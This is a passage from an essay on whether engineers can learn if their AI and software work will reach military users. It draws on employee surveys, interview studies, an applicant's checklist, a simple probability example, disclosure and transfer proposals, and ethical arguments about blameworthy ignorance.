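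| Change of company policy | An employer accepts military work or terms that it used to refuse | Turner; Mayrhofer; Liguori, for the Pentagon agreement | No |

Several accounts involve more than one route. Google and Clarifai were subcontractors on Maven, and if Clarifai really had decided against military customers, O'Sullivan's case also involved a policy change. Liguori's objection to Nimbus belongs under shared infrastructure. Her account differs from Nasr's because her own project apparently never reached an army.

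Better disclosure would have made the most difference to the Figure Eight workers. Each new batch of images was in effect a new job with a customer already in place, and one line at the top of the task could have named that customer. The workers could then have chosen a different task, although someone earning $1 an hour may not feel free to turn work down.

Disclosure at hiring would have helped Liguori with Nimbus too, because Google had signed the contract two years before she arrived. It would have done little for most of the Google staff who protested in 2018, or for anyone already at Clarifai when it won its Maven contract. They needed to hear about Maven when their employers took it on. Zeiler says he told the project team at that point, and two people moved to other work as a result. That choice did not help colleagues outside the team, whose improvements to the standard product may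 have reached Maven anyway.

Companies have reasons not to tell applicants who their customers are. Zeiler says the Maven contract required secrecy, and Clarifai does not normally discuss its clients, civilian or military. A company could still tell applicants that armed forces use its product without naming which ones. The warning would have to be fairly specific to be useful. "Our customers may include governments" is true of almost every large software company, and it would add little to what Clarifai's staff had already heard about a "government initiative".

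Nasr claims, without giving examples, that even weapons manufacturers let employees choose whether to work on military or dual-use products. A firm can make that choice clearer by separating its military work, as Clarifai did in 2018 when it set up a subsidiary, Neural Net One, to handle government contracts. Zeiler said staffing issues were one reason. Anyone applying to Neural Net One would know that the customer was a government and could ask which part of it. Someone applying to the parent company would learn less about who would use their work, since the subsidiary was presumably selling the parent's technology.

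With shared infrastructure, even the employer may not know about the uses it would have to disclose. Microsoft did not look at its customer's files, and Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seems to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon deploys its AI. An employer in this position can give engineers a list of customers and promise to tell them about any misuse it discovers, but it cannot guarantee that it will discover misuse.

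A company may sell an existing product to an army years after an engineer has finished her work on it, as when an army licensed a supermarket's route-planning program three years later. When hiring, a company could promise to announce any first sale to an army before signing the contract, so that staff would have time to object or leave.

Nothing an employer says at hiring can rule out a change of policy. Turner had more access than a job applicant would. He worked at DeepMind, knew about the negotiations and could send his proposal to its chief executive, yet he says senior managers told him Google would not sign.

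## Surveys of engineers and the evidence open to a job applicant

Two American surveys found that most AI and software professionals accept at least some military work. The engineers who talk to journalists about such work mostly object to it, but surveys also reach people with other views. Respondents' answers depended heavily on what the work would be used for, which a job applicant often cannot find out.

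### Willingness and the application

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, surveyed AI professionals for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They held focus groups in late 2019 and sent the survey between March and May 2020. They searched LinkedIn for people with skills such as machine learning who worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas, then invited a random sample of about 4,000. Only 160 (4%) replied.

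Of the 140 respondents who answered a general question about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, about 38% felt positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative.

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five invented contracts that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. The share who were willing was 86% for predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 81% for the same work alongside US allies, and 42% for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were small, and the 42% represents eight people out of 19, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two-thirds. But the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

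The low response rate is a bigger problem. The respondents resembled the target population in where they worked and how large their employers were, but people with strong views about the military may have been more or less likely to reply. In a pilot, removing references to defence from the invitation did not noticeably change the response rate, which is weak evidence that the topic did not put people off. CSET later dated the survey to 2019 and reported 164 responses, a rate of 1.4%. The original report is probably more reliable, since it describes each wave of invitations.

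*Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) describes a RAND survey of software engineers conducted between December 2020 and April 2021. It received 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1%. Respondents included graduates of leading computer science departments, staff at three large software companies and employees of defence contractors. Most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, and an overwhelming majority were comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses such as disaster relief. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Nearly 90% thought force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, so this was not a general objection to force.

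As CSET points out, RAND asked which uses of AI people were comfortable with, while Georgetown asked what they would work on. An engineer might be glad that an army uses AI to organise its supplies and still not want to write the software.

Questions about weapons get a more hostile response. In another survey, summarised in the newsletter article *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, 58% of respondents strongly opposed developing AI-driven weapons, and 31% said they would resign if their job required them to work on such projects.

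The Georgetown and RAND surveys came years before the leading AI companies made their agreements for classified networks in 2026, and opinion may have changed since. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from more than 4,000 AI researchers, but *Visions, values, voices* (2025) dates the fieldwork to summer 2024. Evidence about employers is also thin. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* identifies only one contemporary study of how much ethics affects AI firms' willingness to work with the Department.

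The researchers in the Georgetown experiment told participants how the technology would be used, but this is less clear in real projects. An army could use a weather forecast to time an attack or to plan disaster relief. Trusilo and Danks note that Microsoft was developing its HoloLens headset for commercial purposes while the US Army tested it on soldiers, so an engineer on that product could have been doing both civilian work and work very close to the survey's battlefield contract.

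Only 17% of respondents said they always knew the source of a project's funding, and another 14% knew more than half the time. Respondents may also have been unaware of contracts held by their employers. Public records showed that 63% worked at a company that had held a Department contract since 2015. Just over half said they had ever worked for an organisation with such contracts, and 56% of those were describing a past job, so roughly a quarter reported a contract at their current employer. Aiken and colleagues call the self-reports and the records similar, but they compared the 63% with the share who reported ever having such an employer. Part of the gap may be due to contracts that ended before the respondent joined.

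### How developers think about later uses

Interviews help explain why so many engineers do not know. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most modern software is modular, meaning programmers build it from separate parts and can use a part without knowing how it works inside. Widder and Nafus found that modularity also encourages engineers to see harm as the responsibility of whoever handles the part before or after them.

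Engineers who made general tools were the most likely to see harm as remote. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. He did not see how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

Engineers closer to the finished product could see its uses more easily, but their employers sometimes kept them away from customers. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality services for defence clients said program managers acted as a "buffer", and that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He knew his clients were military, but Widder and Nafus suggest that the arrangement could still keep an engineer from learning much about a use such as training drone pilots.

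Some participants wanted to know more about who used their software. One could not necessarily say whether the US Army used his team's framework, and said he would really like to know where people used his software and for what purpose. Another participant's company released its framework both as an open download and as one that required an email address. He preferred the second because the company then knew who its users were and could contact them. He might learn from an address that an army had the framework, but not how the army used it.

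Later research on AI supply chains describes the same problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns of a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on Widder and Nafus for the point that engineers take responsibility only for the parts they control. In an earlier interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users. Someone working on healthcare AI, however, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

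Developers can also know about dual use in general without thinking much about how it applies to their own work. For *Vision or Threat*, Schwartz, Guntrum and Reuter (2022) asked 72 people working on autonomous driving for an interview, and 25 agreed. All but one lived in Germany. Fifteen said they had thought about dual use, but seven of those had given little or no thought to it in their own field.

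When asked which technologies could move between civilian and military use, participants readily named radar, image processing, infrared cameras and software that works out a vehicle's position. Ten knew that armed forces could use their research or were already doing so to some extent. Ten also mentioned the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by DARPA. They had difficulty connecting this knowledge to a small daily task, and one said that each person is "only a very small part of the big picture".

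Only seven of them exchanged information about dual use with colleagues, in one case about once a year. Fourteen said their employers had internal compliance guidelines, and nine did not know whether their employers had any. The guidelines made no apparent difference to awareness, perhaps because people rarely discussed them.

Neither interview study can show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts, and Schwartz and colleagues heard from about a third of the people they approached. Before asking interviewees about their own work, Schwartz and colleagues suggested to them that civilian technology can have military uses, so engineers may think of this even less often without a prompt.

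### What an applicant can check

An applicant has several ways to look for military customers before accepting a job.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance in the advertisement | The employer expects the post to involve classified work | Unclassified military projects |
| Export-control notice | The job gives access to controlled technology | Who buys the product |
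| Public contract and subcontract records | Direct government customers, with dates and amounts | Classified work, resellers and firms further down the chain |
| Usage policy | What the company currently lets customers do | Who the customers are, and future changes |
| Investors and named customers | Which markets the company hopes to enter | Customers it does not name |
| Questions at interview | Plans not yet public, and whether staff can refuse work | Anything the interviewer does not know or may not say |

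A clearance requirement is probably the strongest sign of military work in a job advertisement. In *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, the recruitment plan for the RAND survey, Ryseff proposed finding defence engineers either by employer or by job title and clearance status. A clearance requirement does not prove that the work is military, because intelligence agencies and civilian departments also have classified projects. The absence of a requirement is weaker evidence of civilian work, because an engineer without clearance can spend years improving a commercial product that someone else installs on a classified network.

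The employer's name is a weaker signal than it used to be. The same plan classed Google, Microsoft and Amazon as companies that do not typically take Department contracts. All three now have agreements for the Department's classified networks, so RAND's categories went out of date within about six years.

Contract records are worth searching even for people who think they know the company. In January 2026, while still at DeepMind, Alex Turner looked into technology companies' links with the US Department of Homeland Security, and he writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he was surprised to learn of his own employer's contracts. The department is not part of the armed forces, but the same search would work for a military customer.

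The US government's spending site also lists subcontracts that prime contractors report, but generally only those they sign themselves. Google's and Clarifai's subcontracts for Project Maven could in principle have appeared there. Figure Eight was one step further down the chain of subcontracts, so a search for its name might have found nothing even if every firm had followed the rules.

A company's investors can be an earlier clue than its sales, because they often invest before it has a product. If one of them is In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, someone in government probably expects the technology to be useful, though an agency may not have bought anything. Investment from an ordinary venture fund is little evidence either way, since its partners may also be hoping for military sales.

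Direct questions can cover things that no database contains. An applicant could ask:

- whether any armed force or intelligence agency uses the product, including through a partner or reseller
- whether the company has bid for military work or discussed it with a possible customer
- who pays for the team's work
- whether staff hear about a new military customer before or after the company signs
- whether an engineer can decline a project without harming her career

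A future teammate asked about military work may be honest and still not know, as the Georgetown figures on funding suggest, so an engineer's "I don't think so" is weak evidence. Someone in sales or the legal department is more likely to know about contracts, though confidentiality may limit what they can say. "We have no military customers and would tell staff before taking one" is a useful answer, especially in writing.

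### The chance of a military user over four years

Even a complete answer at interview can go out of date. In a hypothetical example, an engineer joins a team whose component has no military user but has an independent 10% chance of gaining one each year. The chance that it gains none in four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that it gains at least one is about 34%.

The 10% is not an estimate of the real rate, which an applicant can only guess. The four-year figure depends heavily on that rate, and would be about 19% at 5% a year and about 59% at 20% a year.

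The 34% rises to about 48% if there is already a one-in-five chance that the component has a military user nobody has mentioned. Checking for existing customers can reduce that part of the uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about future sales.

The calculation also gives every component the same risk. Suppose that half of all components have no chance of military use and the other half have a 20% chance each year. The average risk is still 10% in the first year, but it is about 30% over four years instead of 34%. An engineer who can tell which half her component belongs to can replace that average with her own four-year risk, which is either zero or 59%. Knowing whether she works on drone navigation or on a payroll form may therefore be more useful to her than any general statistic.

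It is also unrealistic to treat the years as independent. A company that turns down military work one year may well turn it down again the next, and a war or a change of policy can raise the risk for every product at once. Moving to a competitor would then give less protection than it seems, since several firms may change course in the same year, as the AI developers did.

Finally, the calculation treats all military users alike. An army office that buys one licence to format its reports counts as much as a unit that uses the component to choose targets. The engineer's code may also stay in use after she leaves. If its chance of gaining a military user is 10% a year, the chance over ten years is about 65%.

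### Disclosure, transfers and staff review

The simplest proposal is for employers to tell engineers about a military purpose or customer before assigning them to the work. This would have met one participant's request to know where people used his software. Engineers on a shared product would need the same notice before the first military sale.

Companies reply, as Clarifai did, that they have to keep their customers confidential. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a name or operational details, but a much weaker reason to let someone think a military project is civilian. On some classified projects, even saying that the customer is military may reveal too much, but a general notice that the team does such work would still help.

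A right to transfer would let an engineer decline the project without leaving the company, which fits what people say they would do. In the Georgetown survey, the most common response to the battlefield contracts was to avoid working on them, while few respondents considered resigning or protesting in public. A large company can usually find the objector other work, but a start-up with one product may not be able to. Transfers also help little when every team contributes to the model that the army uses.

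Staff or union review goes further by giving employees a say in whether the company takes the contract. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter arguing that AI is now too powerful for companies to treat decisions about its use as routine business agreements (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Some engineers want a say even when they agree with the result. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns. He supported the decision but wished staff had been able to contribute to it.

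Review by staff would not necessarily stop military work. If a company's staff resembled the Georgetown sample, more of them would support military work than oppose it when asked about it in general. The result of a review would depend on the application and on the large group who are neutral.

Employers mainly object that elected governments, not companies or their staff, should decide defence policy. Aiken and colleagues also quote Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, on the duty to give good equipment to soldiers sent into danger, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said the country would be "in trouble" if big technology firms turned away from the Department. Microsoft's Brad Smith argued in 2018 that working with the Department would also let the company take part in the debate over responsible use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes military use of AI and worries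 that military organisations "put duty before morality".

Americans disagree about how far technology companies may set limits on their products. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, reports a poll in which 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans agreed that these companies have a responsibility to set such limits. Support fell to 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans when the question mentioned restricting uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

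The argument from elected government is strongest against a staff veto, particularly where the government has few other suppliers. It has little force against staff transfers, because a government can set defence policy without requiring any particular engineer to carry it out. It also has little force against disclosure, because voters gain nothing when an engineer does not know what she is building.

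The remedies all depend on staff being able to speak up. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study of AI workers who kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of harming their reputations. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened technology workers' influence, and that these workers have never been especially well organised. A right to transfer is less useful to employees who fear being the first to lose their jobs in the next round of redundancies.

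Review panels may also favour objections that can be measured. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) drew on 75 interviews with technologists and found that AI ethics work had gained some legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. A panel used to that approach might take a measured error rate seriously but struggle with an engineer's objection to the customer.

Universities can make a collective commitment instead. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) argues for civil clauses, which commit an institution to research for civilian purposes, and for a firm separation between civilian and military research. A student could check for such a clause before applying. But like the EU's civil-only rule, the clause would govern the aim of the research, not what a company does with the published results. The political trend in Germany is also against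 such clauses, as the coalition government has promised to remove obstacles to dual-use and civil-military research.

### Whether not knowing excuses the engineer

One view is that engineers are not to blame for uses they could not have foreseen. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ignorance of the particular circumstances can excuse an action. The code of ethics of the IEEE, an international engineering society, requires members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public, but they cannot disclose a use they have no way of knowing about. The view also fits projects with many contributors, where it is hard to hold any one person accountable for the harm a system does. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands".

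The other view is that an engineer who knows of a general risk has a duty to ask about it. Aristotle also partly supports this view, since he blamed people for ignorance they could have avoided. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, members should consider the effects of their decisions on everyone affected. If a system's future risks are hard to predict, they should also reassess those risks often while people use it, or not deploy it. By that standard, uncertainty about later uses is a reason for more checking. Trusilo and Danks, who reject ignorance as an excuse in the case of AI, would agree.

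A duty to ask about every possible use could become absurd. The philosopher John Forge's definition of dual use, which Schwartz and colleagues adopt, helps to limit the duty. Forge applies the term only where there is a high enough risk that someone could use the item to make a weapon, or a great enough threat that it could serve in an improvised one, and he says these judgements depend on context. Under this definition, someone writing software to track people from the air would have a greater duty to ask than someone balancing an electricity grid. But the duty would not cover much of the work that troubles engineers, such as storing an army's intercepted phone calls, because a storage service is not a weapon.

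Widder and Nafus base a different approach on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability". They want engineers to answer for what they can see from their own position and to build working relationships with the people who supply and use their code. They do not expect each engineer to foresee every result. An engineer on an open-source library might not be able to trace all its users, but she could ask her employer to keep in touch with the known ones.

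Aiken and colleagues asked 62 AI professionals who should deal with the harmful effects of new AI. Nearly all named national governments, and 91% named companies. Those who also held individual researchers responsible ranked them last. Governments and companies do have more power to prevent harm, but they need engineers to tell them what a system can do, so engineers still have a duty to ask.

The two views are more compatible than they seem, because the first concerns blame for a particular use and the second concerns what an engineer should do before she can know about that use. Asking about military use at interview, and again when the product or its customers change, is easy, at least for someone who can risk annoying an employer. An engineer who has asked and received an honest "no" has a good excuse if an army later buys the product without her knowledge. That excuse does not cover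 any work she does after she learns of the sale, though it still covers what she did before.

Evasive answers are harder to deal with. If an employer says only that it cannot discuss its customers, the engineer has met her duty to ask but must still decide whether to take the job. The refusal doesn't by itself show that the work is military, since civilian clients want confidentiality too. She should probably give it more weight if the product is drone navigation than if it is a payroll program. She can also reasonably ask for a right to transfer before she signs.
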